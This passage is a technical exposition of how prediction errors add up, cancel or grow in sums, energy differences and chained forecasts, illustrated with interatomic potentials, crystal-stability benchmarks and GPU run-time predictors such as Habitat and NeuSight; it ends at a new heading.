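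Errors are correlated when the same thing affects all the parts of a total. For example, if a model ignores the weather, it will underestimate the heating bill of every house in a street in a cold month. Such errors may average to zero over many months, but they are as harmful as a bias when someone needs the total for a single month.

### Adding does not amplify relative error

The 30% in the last row of the table looks dramatic, but it is no larger than the relative error of each part. This is true in general if all the parts are positive. Write $y_i$ for the true size of part $i$ and $w_i = y_i / \sum_j y_j$ for its share of the total. Then

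$$\frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sum_i y_i} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_i}{y_i}.$$

The relative error of the total is an average of the parts' relative errors, weighted by their shares of the total, which are positive and add up to one. It therefore lies between the smallest and largest of those errors. If every part is predicted to within 10%, so is the total, however many parts there are and however their errors are correlated.

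A shift increases the error of a total much more than that of a single part because it gives the parts' errors a common sign, so they stop cancelling. In the table, the bias of 0.3 roughly triples the typical error of a single part, from 10% to 32%, but raises the error of a total of 100 parts thirtyfold, from 1% to 30%. The total loses nearly all of the tenfold advantage in accuracy that cancellation gave it over its parts.

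Errors also cancel less when one part dominates the total. If one part makes up half of a total and 99 equal parts make up the rest, independent errors of 10% in each part produce an error of 5% in the total. With 100 equal parts, the error would be 1%.

The argument applies only when the parts are positive, as the run times of a program's operations are. It does not cover a polygenic score, which adds positive and negative effects. The true total must also equal the sum of the true parts. If a buyer gets a discount for buying a whole street of houses, the predicted total will be too high even if the predicted price of each house is exactly right.

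### The chance that one part is unfamiliar

A total with many parts will probably include some that are out-of-distribution, even if such parts are rare. If each of 100 parts has a 2% chance of being OOD, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them is OOD is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} = 87\%.$$

With ten parts the chance is 18%, and with a thousand it is almost 100%. Lortaraprasert and colleagues note that a large crystal can belong to a familiar phase and still contain an atom that is, strictly speaking, out of distribution.

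One unfamiliar part often has little effect on the total. On average, two of the 100 parts are OOD, and if the model underestimates each by 30%, the total is only 0.6% too low. A single part can make the total badly wrong only if its error is many times its size. For example, predicting 51 for a part of size 1 makes the total 50% too high.

However, unfamiliar parts tend to come in groups. If the 100 parts consist of ten sets of ten identical parts, the chance that any are OOD falls to 18%, but when one part is OOD, so are the other nine in its set, and all ten have the same error. The expected number of OOD parts is still two. The total is accurate more often than with independent parts, but its errors are larger when they occur.

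### Bias and random error in the energy of water

Most interatomic potentials predict a material's energy as a sum of contributions from its atoms, which makes them a good test of these formulas. Quantum-mechanical calculations normally give only the total energy, so researchers can check the predicted total but not each atom's contribution.

Kellner and Ceriotti (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, describe two extreme cases. In a perfect crystal whose atoms all have identical surroundings, the model makes the same error for every atom, so the error of the total grows in proportion to the number of atoms $N$. In a thin gas of randomly chosen molecules, the errors should be independent, so the error of the total grows as $\sqrt N$.

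Both kinds of error appeared in liquid water. Kellner and Ceriotti trained a potential on water at many densities and temperatures. They then simulated boxes of water of different sizes, all at the same density and at 500 kelvin, and recalculated the energies with the quantum-mechanical method. The bias, meaning the average error over all boxes of a given size, grew roughly in proportion to the number of molecules. After they subtracted the bias, the remaining error grew roughly as the square root of the number of molecules.

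They explain the bias by the shared density. The potential is slightly wrong about the average energy of water at that density, and every molecule in every box has this error. The remainder comes from the random distortions of individual molecules, which are largely independent. If the bias per molecule is $b$ and the random error per molecule is $s$, the squared error of the total is

$$(bN)^2 + s^2 N,$$

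and the two terms are equal at $N = (s/b)^2$. Suppose the random error is ten times as large as the bias. For a single molecule, the bias then raises the root mean squared error by only 0.5%, which few tests would detect. At 100 molecules the two contribute equally, and at 10,000 the bias is ten times as large as the random error. A test on small systems can therefore miss the error that dominates in large ones.

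### Results that fit a square root

In other measurements, the total error seems to grow only with the square root of the number of atoms, $N$. Morrow, Gardner and Deringer (2022), in *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials*, evaluated a potential for carbon on structures of different sizes. When they divided the errors in total energy by $\sqrt N$, the distribution of the results no longer depended on size. The error per atom, which most papers report, fell steadily as the structures grew. Under this rule, the same potential has half the error per atom on 64 atoms that it has on 16. Morrow and colleagues recommend comparing potentials on structures of equal size, or dividing the total error by $\sqrt N$.

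The carbon result is consistent with the water experiment. The carbon structures were of many types and came from the potential's own reference database. Fitting a model to total energies removes most of the bias that such structures share, so the remaining error should be mostly random. The water boxes all had the same density, and a bias at that density could persist because errors at other densities offset it during training.

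Willow, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing*, also report a square-root law, but for predicted uncertainty. They derive it by assuming that the errors of different atoms are independent. To check it, they copied a 64-atom cell of boron nitride to make systems of 128, 256 and 512 atoms, and plotted actual errors against predicted uncertainties. The uncertainties rose with system size, and the lines fitted to the points for each size were parallel, which they take as confirmation of the law.

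The parallel lines are weak evidence that the errors are independent, because they would also appear if the uncertainty grew as some other power of $N$. If the copies are exact, the same surroundings recur in every copy, and so do the errors. The actual error must then grow eightfold from 64 to 512 atoms, as in the perfect crystal, while the square-root law predicts a factor of 2.8. A model whose uncertainty followed that law would therefore underestimate its error more with each added copy.

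The same study shows how a shift away from the training data can affect a sum. The researchers trained three graph neural networks only on liquid boron nitride and tested them on solid forms. The table gives root mean squared errors, in electronvolts (eV) for energy and eV per angstrom for forces.

| Network | Energy, liquid | Energy, solid | Forces, liquid | Forces, solid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
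| MACE | 0.15 | 11.2 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| NequIP | 0.33 | 1.86 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| RACE | 0.41 | 1.57 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

The energy error of MACE rose 76-fold while its force error hardly changed, and the other two networks predicted forces better in the solids than in the liquid. The likely explanation is a bias shared by the energy predictions for individual atoms. An error that is the same for all arrangements of the atoms does not affect the forces, because the force on an atom depends on how the energy changes when the atom moves. In the total energy, that error adds up over all the atoms. A bias of about 0.18 eV per atom would produce an error of 11.2 eV in a cell of 64 atoms. Root mean squared errors alone cannot show whether the errors had a common sign, and the MACE figures come from a single training run. Still, someone who checked only the forces would have concluded that all three networks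 work well on solids.

Kellner and Ceriotti found a milder version of this in water, where the shared bias in the energies had very little effect on the forces. They conclude that, for water, no single scaling law relates the uncertainty of the parts to that of the total.

### Carrying an ensemble through a sum

If no single law applies, the uncertainty of a total cannot be calculated from the uncertainties of its parts alone. It also depends on the correlations between their errors, and a model that outputs one number and one margin of error per part does not provide these. An ensemble does, if its user keeps the members separate until the end. Each member $k$ predicts all the parts and adds up its own total, and the spread of these totals is the uncertainty:

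$$\hat Y^{(k)} = \sum_i \hat f^{(k)}(x_i), \qquad \sigma_Y^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big(\hat Y^{(k)} - \bar Y\big)^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of members and $\bar Y$ is the average of their totals. The next table shows an ensemble of three models and a total of two parts. In one case the members that predict a low value for the first part also do so for the second, and in the other case they predict a high one.

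| Member | First part | Second part (same direction) | Total | Second part (opposite direction) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Every part has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. Combining these numbers as if the errors were independent gives an uncertainty of 0.14 for the total, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second. Adding up each member's predictions separately gives the right uncertainty in both cases and doesn't require estimating a correlation.

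Kellner and Ceriotti applied this method to their water boxes with an ensemble of 64 members, which share every network layer except the last to save computation. A large ensemble is useful because a standard deviation calculated from five members is uncertain by about 35%, compared with 9% for 64. The predicted uncertainty had the same two components as the actual error, one growing roughly in proportion to the number of molecules and the other roughly as the square root of that number.

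The ensemble estimated the pattern of the errors more accurately than their sizes. It overestimated the bias, so its uncertainties for the total energy were too large. Rescaling the spread by a constant to correct this would also shrink the random part by the same factor.

The spread across members also gives the uncertainty of quantities other than sums, if one calculates the quantity separately from each member's predictions. This can take a lot of computing time if the calculation is a long simulation, so Kellner and Ceriotti ran one simulation and estimated how its averages would have changed under each member. Such estimates can be unreliable if the formula does not suit the quantity. For the heat capacity of water, a standard approximation gave −0.8 ± 20.9 in their units, although a heat capacity cannot be negative. A formula better suited to this quantity gave 14.64 ± 0.47.

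Disagreement between ensemble members does not reveal an error that they all make in the same direction, whether they predict a single value or a sum. Kellner and Ceriotti tested the water potential on water with a surface, although its training data contained no surfaces. The ensemble's error estimates were correctly larger than for ordinary water, but still significantly too small.

### Small differences between large predictions

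Subtracting one prediction from another can make the relative error arbitrarily large. Suppose a model predicts two quantities whose true values are 100 and 99, with independent random errors that are typically about 1. Each prediction is accurate to about 1%, but the difference has a true value of 1 and a typical error of about 1.4, or 140%. The weighted-average argument does not apply here because one of the terms is negative.

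Correlation, which harms a sum, helps here. The variance of the difference between two predictions is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho),$$

so a correlation of 0.9 reduces the typical error in this example from 1.4 to 0.45. A bias that is the same in both predictions cancels completely.

The stability of compounds depends on such small differences. A compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Its decomposition energy is its own energy minus that of the best competing mixture, so a negative value means that the compound is stable. Take three compounds of elements A and B with the following formation energies, in eV per atom:

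| Compound | Formation energy |
|---|---|
| A₃B | −0.60 |
| AB | −1.00 |
| AB₃ | −1.30 |

A mixture with equal numbers of atoms in A₃B and AB₃ has the same composition as AB and an energy of −0.95. The decomposition energy of AB is therefore −0.05, and AB is stable by a small margin. If a model predicts all three energies with independent, normally distributed errors of 0.06, the decomposition energy has an error of

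$$0.06 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14} = 0.073,$$

and the model will call AB unstable about 25% of the time. If the three errors are always equal, the model will never make this mistake.

Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues (2020), in *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies*, tested this on 85,014 compositions from the Materials Project. Formation energies averaged −1.42 eV per atom, with an average deviation from the mean of 0.95 eV per atom. Decomposition energies averaged 0.06 eV per atom, with an average deviation of only 0.12. The researchers trained models on formation energies, then used each model's predictions to work out which compounds were stable.

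Each model's average error was almost the same for decomposition energies as for formation energies, although decomposition energies vary only about an eighth as much. Six models used only the chemical formula. Five of these correctly classified 58% to 65% of the compounds as stable or unstable. Calling every compound unstable would have been right 60% of the time. The sixth, Roost, reached 76%. A seventh model, CGCNN, also used the crystal structure and reached 80%.

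A harder test used 267 compounds of lithium, manganese, oxygen and one other metal, of which nine were stable. The researchers removed all 267 from the training data. All six formula-based models predicted formation energies more accurately for these compounds than for the full set, presumably because the training data contained thousands of similar oxides. Yet none identified more than three of the nine stable compounds, and the one that identified three also wrongly classified 24 others as stable. Their errors were small, but still too large compared with the energy differences that decide stability, so the failure did not come from large errors far from the training data.

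CGCNN identified five of the nine, with six false positives. However, it was given each compound's true structure, which a chemist looking for new materials would not have. Training the formula-based models directly on decomposition energies did not help, as they then classified all 267 compounds as unstable. Decomposition energy is hard to learn from a formula because it depends on both the compound and its competitors.

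Density functional theory (DFT), the quantum-mechanical method that produced the training data, is much better at predicting energy differences. Compared with experiments, its formation energies are typically wrong by 0.1 to 0.2 eV per atom, but its decomposition energies are wrong by about 0.04 eV per atom for many reactions. This is because its errors are similar for chemically similar compounds and largely cancel when one energy is subtracted from another.

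In a test by Bartel and colleagues, the errors of learned models partly cancel in this way, although the researchers conclude that they don't. They replaced each model's errors with random draws from the same set of errors, which removed any similarity between the errors of related compounds. The average error of the decomposition energies then rose by 148% for the simplest model, 80% for Roost and 26% for CGCNN. CGCNN, the most accurate model, benefited least from cancellation. It did better because its formation-energy errors were smaller to begin with, at 0.034 eV per atom compared with about 0.06 for Roost.

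### Stability predictions in 2025 and 2026

*Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) describes decomposition energy as a more stringent test than average error, because small errors that differ between compounds easily change which ones appear stable. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) presented the Matbench Discovery benchmark partly because a model can predict formation energies accurately and still predict stability poorly.

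Models have since improved. In 2022, the potential M3GNet had an F1 score of 0.57 for identifying stable crystals on this benchmark and an average error of 0.075 eV per atom. The top model on the Matbench Discovery leaderboard dated October 31, 2026, has an F1 score of 0.935 and an average error of 0.017 eV per atom.

According to Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics*, the benchmark always takes the energies of competing compounds from DFT, so these scores do not test differences between two predictions. Using DFT energies removes the model's errors on the competitors, but it also prevents those errors from cancelling the model's error on the compound being tested. In the example with A and B, using the model's energies throughout would be more accurate than using DFT energies for the competitors if the correlation between the model's errors were above one third.

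*How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) does use each model's own energies for all the compounds, and the results are similarly good, with F1 scores of 0.921 and 0.893 in one comparison. The paper also gives a clear example of errors cancelling. A consistent change in the energy assigned to a pure element can change how models rank on formation energy but not on stability, because a compound and its competing mixture contain the same number of atoms of each element, so the change affects both equally.

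Most of the progress since 2020 probably comes from smaller errors in the individual energies, as it did for CGCNN, but these scores cannot distinguish this from better cancellation of errors. *FP-DeErr* (2026) still recommends that developers of general-purpose potentials measure errors in relative energies and stability instead of relying on average error. Compounds close to the threshold of stability remain hard to classify at any realistic accuracy. If the independent errors in the example were 0.02 eV per atom instead of 0.06, the model would misjudge AB only 2% of the time. But if AB were also stable by only 0.01 eV per atom instead of 0.05, the model would be wrong 34% of the time, even with these smaller errors.

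## Predicting a neural network's run time from its operations

People who train neural networks often have to choose a chip that they can't try first. Most networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are expensive and sometimes scarce. *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference* (Lee, Phanishayee and Mahajan, 2024) mentions waits of up to 52 weeks for Nvidia's H100. A GPU's advertised peak speed is a poor guide to how fast a particular network will run on it. In *A Runtime-Based Computational Performance Predictor for Deep Neural Network Training*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2021) timed an image-generating network on one GPU and predicted its time on others from the ratio of their peak speeds, and every prediction was wrong by at least 42.5%.

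Training repeats the same short calculation many times, so we only need to predict the time of one repetition, called an iteration. An iteration can consist of thousands of operations, but they belong to only a few types, and matrix multiplications usually take most of the time. A GPU generally runs the operations one after another, so the iteration's predicted time is the sum of the operations' predicted times. Its relative error is therefore the average of the operations' relative errors, weighted by each operation's share of the time.

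The sum of the operations' times needs some corrections to match a network's run time. Li, Paolieri and Golubchik (2022), in *Inference Latency Prediction at the Edge*, timed 102 published networks on four phones. The measured times of the operations added up to less than the measured total, but the gap was roughly constant on each phone's GPU, so the researchers added a constant to their predictions. Software also merges some consecutive operations. On the phones' GPUs, this removed over 45% of the separate steps and made the networks 1.22 times as fast on average. Adding up the times of the unmerged operations therefore overestimates the total.

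### Larger matrices and newer chips

Yu and colleagues' tool, Habitat, starts by timing a network on a GPU that the user has. For most types of operation, it uses the measured time to estimate the time on another GPU, scaling it by the ratios of the two GPUs' memory speeds, clock speeds and numbers of parallel units. This doesn't work for four types, including matrix multiplication, because different GPUs run different code for them. For these, Habitat uses neural networks that predict the time from the dimensions of the operation and the specifications of the new GPU.

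Habitat's predictions for whole iterations were off by 11.8% on average, over 30 pairs of GPUs and five networks. The average error for single operations was 18.0% when Habitat used its neural networks and 29.8% when it used the ratios. The predictions for whole iterations were more accurate partly because some of the worst predictions were for operations that take at most 0.3% of the time. But Habitat's neural networks had trained on data from all six GPUs in the test.

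Lee and colleagues tested the published version of Habitat on batched matrix multiplication, in which a GPU multiplies many pairs of matrices at once. Habitat's training data for this operation included no matrices more than 1,024 numbers wide. Its errors reached 38% for larger matrices, and 127% on the A100, a GPU newer than any in its training data.

They also tested a linear-regression method that Li, Sun and Jog published in 2023. It assumes that run time is proportional to the amount of arithmetic, and that a new GPU's speed is proportional to its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from memory. The method predicted poorly for small matrices, which leave much of a GPU idle, and for new GPUs.

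Lee and colleagues then tested whether a larger predictor would solve the problem. They compared plain neural networks like Habitat's with transformers, the type of network used in most language models.

| Predictor | Layers | Error, dimensions below 1,024 | Error, some dimensions above 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 8 | 28.0% | 70.9% |
| Plain network | 16 | 22.3% | 81.4% |
| Transformer | 3 | 22.3% | 126.1% |
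| Transformer | 6 | 21.0% | 86.4% |

Doubling the depth of the plain network reduced its in-distribution error but increased its OOD error. Doubling the depth of the transformer reduced both, though its OOD error was still higher than either plain network's. Four predictors are too few to show how depth affects extrapolation. But two of them had the same in-distribution error of 22.3%, while their OOD errors were 81.4% and 126.1%, so in-distribution error was little help in choosing between them.

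These predictors have to extrapolate a quantity that rises steeply. Multiplying two square matrices takes an amount of arithmetic that grows with the cube of their width, so matrices 4,096 wide need 64 times as much as matrices 1,024 wide.

### How NeuSight splits an operation

NeuSight, a tool built by Lee and colleagues, calculates most of the run time from known facts about the GPU and uses a neural network only for the rest. A user could use it to estimate, for example, how long an A100 takes to multiply two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices.

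1. GPU software divides the output matrix into tiles, which are typically 32 to 256 numbers wide. With tiles of 128 by 128, there are 16 × 16 = 256 of them.
2. The A100 has 108 processors. If each works on one tile at a time, the GPU needs three waves to get through all 256.
3. A GPU cannot exceed its peak rate of arithmetic, or work faster than its memory can supply numbers. Here the arithmetic is the tighter limit, at 19.5 trillion operations per second, or 181 billion per processor. A tile needs 67 million, so it takes at least 0.37 milliseconds.
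4. A neural network predicts the utilisation, which is the fraction of this maximum speed that the GPU will reach. If the utilisation is 0.8, a tile takes 0.46 milliseconds.
5. Three waves then take 1.4 milliseconds. NeuSight repeats the calculation for every operation in the network and adds up the results.

As a formula, with the speed limit given per processor, this is

$$\text{time} = \text{waves} \times \frac{\text{arithmetic per tile}}{\text{speed limit} \times \text{utilisation}}, \qquad \text{utilisation} = \alpha - \frac{\beta}{\text{waves}}.$$

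The neural network outputs $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both between 0 and 1. The formula reflects that GPUs work more efficiently when they have many tiles to process, up to a limit. In the example, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$ give the utilisation of 0.8.

If the matrices are twice as wide, there are 1,024 tiles in ten waves, and each tile needs twice as much arithmetic. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the predicted time rises sixfold, to 8.5 milliseconds, but the utilisation rises only from 0.80 to 0.87, so the neural network has to extrapolate a quantity that barely changes. Even with tiling, the larger operation is partly outside the range of the training data. Each tile uses whole rows of one matrix and whole columns of the other, so its arithmetic grows with their length, and NeuSight's training data for batched multiplications also stopped at 1,024.

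Because utilisation stays below 1, NeuSight cannot predict a time shorter than the GPU's limits allow. It can still predict one that is far too long, because the formula doesn't keep utilisation well above zero. In *TileSight*, Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2026) saw an extreme case with the *PipeWeave* (2026) tool, which also combines physical formulas with learned parts and keeps utilisation between 0 and 1. In three of 22 tests, an input exceeded the largest value in the tool's training data, about 131,000. The predicted utilisation dropped to zero, and dividing by it left no valid prediction.

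### Errors for operations and whole networks

Lee and colleagues trained NeuSight on five Nvidia GPUs released between 2016 and 2020, and retrained the two earlier methods on the same data. They tested all three on six language models and eight GPUs, three of which were not in the training data. The table gives average errors as percentages of the measured time. A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Inference means running a trained network.

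| | NeuSight | Habitat | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batched matrix multiplication | 13.8% | 123.2% | 30.0% |
| Fully connected layers | 13.9% | 799.3% | 152.6% |
| Whole networks, inference | 9.7% | 220.9% | 61.2% |
| Whole networks, training | 7.3% | 725.8% | 58.3% |
| Whole networks, new GPUs | 8.1% | 724.3% | 94.0% |
| Largest error on new GPUs | 28.2% | 4,529.9% | 435.9% |

Habitat's very large errors are overestimates, because a predicted time can't be more than 100% too short. Its worst prediction was 46 times the true run time. The paper's introduction gives a lower average error for Habitat, 140%, but NeuSight was far more accurate by either figure.

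The researchers also predicted run times from the physical limits alone, assuming that every GPU ran at its maximum possible speed. This approach needs no training data, and its errors were 31.2% for inference and 31.9% for training, lower than those of both earlier methods. NeuSight's advantage over those methods may therefore come largely from the physical limits, and these results don't show how much the tiles add.

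Some of the new GPUs also resembled GPUs in the training data. One was an A100 with more and faster memory than the A100 in the training data. In a separate test on AMD GPUs, NeuSight's errors on the MI250, which was not in the training data, were 8.8% for inference and 15.7% for training. But the paper lists identical specifications for the MI250 and the MI210, which was in the training data.

The H100 was a harder test, with a peak speed 3.4 times the highest in the training data. NeuSight divides speeds by the number of processors, which reduces the H100's figure to only 1.4 times the training maximum. NeuSight also takes the ratio of peak speed to memory bandwidth as an input, and the H100's ratio is well inside the training range. The L4, the third new GPU, has a ratio more than twice the training maximum.

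The paper lists individual results for two language models, each with two batch sizes (the number of inputs processed at once). NeuSight's predictions for the L4 were too short in all four cases, by 10% to 20%. Its errors on the familiar A100 were between 4% and 9%. On the H100 they ranged from 3% to 23% and went in both directions. Four cases per GPU are not many, but the L4 results suggest a bias that does not cancel out when the predicted times of the operations are added up.

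### Which operations matter

NeuSight was less accurate on layer normalization because the operation is so short that its time is hard to predict, but this hardly affected the totals. The next table shows how the run time of GPT2-Large, one of the six language models, divides among operations on an H100, and how much a 50% error on each type would change the total.

| Operation | Share of run time | Effect of a 50% error on the total |
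|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers | 62.8% | 31.4% |
| Element-wise operations, such as addition | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| Batched matrix multiplication | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Softmax (turns scores into proportions) | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Layer normalization | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.7% |

A 10% error on the fully connected layers would change the total by 6.3%, over ten times as much as a 50% error on layer normalization. Similarly, in the phone study, a linear model was wrong by 60.9% on operations that compute averages but by only 11.7% on whole networks, because the averaging operations usually take less than 5% of the time.

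These shares depend on how people use the network. In *KernelSight-LM*, Yao, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed a single request to a language model and found that matrix multiplications took about 77% of the time while the model processed the prompt. Their share dropped once the model started to generate text, and with long texts most of the time went to attention, the operation that relates each word to earlier ones. A predictor that estimates attention's run time poorly can therefore be accurate for short texts but inaccurate for long ones.

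### New combinations of familiar operations

Splitting a network into its operations should help most when the network is new but its operations are already covered by the training data. In *Efficient Fine-Grained GPU Performance Modeling for Distributed Deep Learning of LLM*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) predicted the time of one training iteration for three language models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, running on up to 128 GPUs on the supercomputers Perlmutter and Vista. They timed single operations on the same machines, using ranges of sizes that covered all three models, and fitted random forests and XGBoost to the results. These tree models cannot continue a trend beyond their training data, but predicting the main computing operations did not require it.

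Many GPUs work in parallel here, so the operations' times can't simply be added up. Data pass through groups of GPUs in stages, as on an assembly line, so the researchers' formula counts the time of the slowest stage and adds the time of any steps that don't overlap with others. The table shows errors for four of their ten tests. A minus sign means the predicted time was too short.

| Model and machine | Forward pass | Backward pass | Exchange of results between GPUs | Update of weights | Total |
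|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, Perlmutter | −13.4% | −12.5% | −1.9% | +1.9% | −8.8% |
| 20 billion, Vista | −9.0% | −8.6% | −49.7% | −46.4% | −9.2% |
| 13 billion, Perlmutter | +0.5% | −11.1% | +5.1% | +7.9% | −5.0% |
| 7 billion, Perlmutter | −1.9% | −1.7% | −31.2% | −16.3% | +1.3% |

On Vista, an error of nearly 50% on the exchange between GPUs had little effect on the predicted total because the exchange takes less than 5% of the time. In the last row, all four predicted parts were too short, yet the total was slightly too long. This could not happen if the total were exactly the sum of its parts, so the formula that combines them must overestimate by about 3% or more. The underestimates of the parts offset some of that error.

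The average error of the totals was 4.98% on Perlmutter and 9.38% on Vista. All five predictions for Vista were too short, which increases the risk of reserving too little computing capacity, although the paper calls them conservative and says that this reduces the risk. The paper also compares its predictions with the fastest iteration, and the average iteration on Vista took 5% to 108% longer than the fastest. In the most variable case, the average iteration took 2.3 times as long as predicted.

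An operation can be of a type found in the training data but differ in size from the examples there. In part of their phone study, Li and colleagues trained predictors on 1,000 randomly generated networks and tested them on the 102 published ones. Convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image, were generally faster in the published networks than in the random ones. Most methods had larger errors on the published networks than on other random networks. A linear model still did well. Trained on only 30 random networks, it had an average error on the published ones of 6.9% for a phone's main processor and 9.1% for its GPU.

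Predicting each operation's run time and adding up the results can also work less well than predicting the whole network's run time at once. *Node-wise Feature Encoding for Neural Performance Prediction* (2026) reports a test in which predictors were trained on nine of ten network families and tested on the remaining one. nn-Meter, which predicts each operation separately, did worse than models that take the structure of the whole network as input. One possible reason is that whole-network models can learn how neighbouring operations affect each other's speed, which a sum of separate predictions leaves out.

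### New chips and new operations

Splitting a network into operations lets a predictor apply the right physical limit to each one, although on a new GPU every operation is still outside the training data. Suppose a network spends 6 milliseconds on operations limited by arithmetic and 6 on operations limited by memory, and a new GPU has three times the arithmetic speed and twice the memory bandwidth. The network should then take 2 + 3 = 5 milliseconds. Someone who knew only the 12-millisecond total could not tell whether to divide it by two, three or something in between. *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems* (2026) describes this limitation in a method that predicts only whole run times. The method's predictions apply only to the chip on which its user took the measurements, and the paper leaves open whether whole run times can be scaled to other chips.

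Later tests suggest that NeuSight's physical limits are not enough to keep its predictions accurate on the newest chips. Mo and colleagues retrained NeuSight and tested it on 703 matrix multiplications on four Nvidia GPUs. Its average error was 33.0%, hardly better than the 33.9% error of predictions made from the physical limits alone. NeuSight was the best method on the A100, which was in its training data, but not on the three newer GPUs. Their own tool, TileSight, had an error of 12.4%. TileSight calculates in detail how arithmetic and data transfers overlap, and is not trained on past run times. Unlike NeuSight, it needs a few short measurements on each new GPU.

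The prediction error on a new GPU depends on the operation. Yao and colleagues trained NeuSight's utilisation formula on three GPUs and tested it on the newer GB200. The error was 13.4% for matrix multiplication but 37.1% for attention during prompt processing, and averaged 22.0% over eight types of operation. Choosing the kind of model separately for each type reduced the average to 12.1%. Using measurements from the GB200 itself reduced it to 3.8%, which suggests that much of the remaining error came from behaviour specific to that chip.

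NeuSight had its largest average error in *Local Zero-Shot Latency Prediction for Low-End GPUs* (Geimer, Fiz and Stripelis, 2026), which tested predictions of training times for image-recognition networks on 21 consumer GPUs. The paper's own method needs no learned predictor. It runs the network on a powerful GPU slowed down to match the weaker GPU's number of processors and clock speed.

| Method | Average error | Median error |
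|---|---|---|
| Slowed-down GPU | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| Habitat | 25.2% | 17.8% |
| NeuSight | 45.1% | 51.0% |
| Ratio of peak speeds | 52.1% | 41.6% |

This ranking of Habitat and NeuSight is the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found. That may be partly because Geimer and colleagues rescaled Habitat's predictions to allow for a difference in how they measured time. The rescaling improved the predictions by over 80%, and they describe no such correction for NeuSight.

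The type of network probably matters more. NeuSight has learned predictors for only five types of operation, and convolution is not one of them. For any other type, it estimates the run time by dividing the amount of data by the memory bandwidth, which ignores the time spent on arithmetic. This is reasonable for minor operations in a language model, but more than half of the 60 networks in the full study were built mainly from convolutions, which need a lot of arithmetic. Predictions made this way should be too short. The errors are consistent with this, since 99% of them were below 87%, and an underestimate can't be off by more than 100%. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well NeuSight's learned predictors work on consumer GPUs.

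## When predictions are fed back in as inputs

When predictions are fed back in as inputs, each step passes its error on to the next, which can enlarge it. The final relative error can therefore be larger than that of the worst step, whereas the relative error of a sum of positive parts is never larger than that of its worst part.

In the chain of monthly house-price forecasts from the first section, the error after a year depends on how accurate a single forecast is and on how much an existing error grows or shrinks each month. If a starting price that is $1,000 too high makes the next month's price $1,100 too high, the error grows even if the model is perfect from then on. If prices tend to return to a long-run level, the same error might shrink to $900.

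### The step-to-step recursion

Let $f$ be the true rule that turns the state $x_t$ into $x_{t+1}$, and $\hat f$ the learned model. The error after one more step is

$$\hat x_{t+1} - x_{t+1} = \underbrace{\hat f(\hat x_t) - f(\hat x_t)}_{\text{new error}} + \underbrace{f(\hat x_t) - f(x_t)}_{\text{old error, carried forward}}.$$

Suppose that the new error is never larger than $\varepsilon$, and that the true rule never multiplies a difference between two states by more than $L$. The size of the error, $e_t$, then satisfies

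$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_T \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}$$

if the chain starts from the true state. For $L = 1$ the bound is simply $\varepsilon T$. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the result in this form, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a similar bound to a 2018 paper by Asadi and colleagues. The table gives the bound for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

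| $L$ | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

If $L$ is below 1, the system is contracting, so earlier errors shrink with each step and the bound on the total error levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-L)$. If $L$ is above 1, a more accurate model helps surprisingly little. With $L = 1.1$, the bound reaches 1 after about 25 steps, and reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold delays this only to about 48. With $L = 1$, the same reduction delays it from 100 steps to 1,000.

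These are worst cases, in which all the new errors have the same sign. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) derives an exact formula for linear models that keeps the signs of the errors, and notes that the total error need not grow steadily with the number of steps. If the new errors are independent and typically 0.01 in size, the typical error after 50 steps is 0.07 for $L = 1$, much less than the bound of 0.5. For $L = 1.1$ it is still 2.6. Cancellation reduces the error less there because the first few errors have grown the most and make up most of the total.

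### Errors that lead away from the training data

The bound requires the new error to stay below $\varepsilon$ at every state the chain visits, but a held-out test measures one-step errors only from true states. Once the chain drifts away from the training data, the new errors are usually larger.

Suppose that the new error rises by $c$ for each unit of distance from the true path. The recursion becomes

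$$e_{t+1} \le (L + c)\,e_t + \varepsilon.$$

With $L = 0.9$ and $c = 0.2$, this is the same recursion as for $L = 1.1$, and the bound after 50 steps rises from 0.1 to 11.6. The real system is still contracting and the held-out error is still 0.01, so a user could not foresee this increase from either.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) uses the learned model's $L$ instead of the true system's. $\varepsilon$ then only has to hold along the true path, where a modeller can measure it. But the model's $L$ has to cover the region between the true path and the chain of predictions, where there may be no data. The learned model can amplify errors there even if the real system would damp them.

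### Copying an expert

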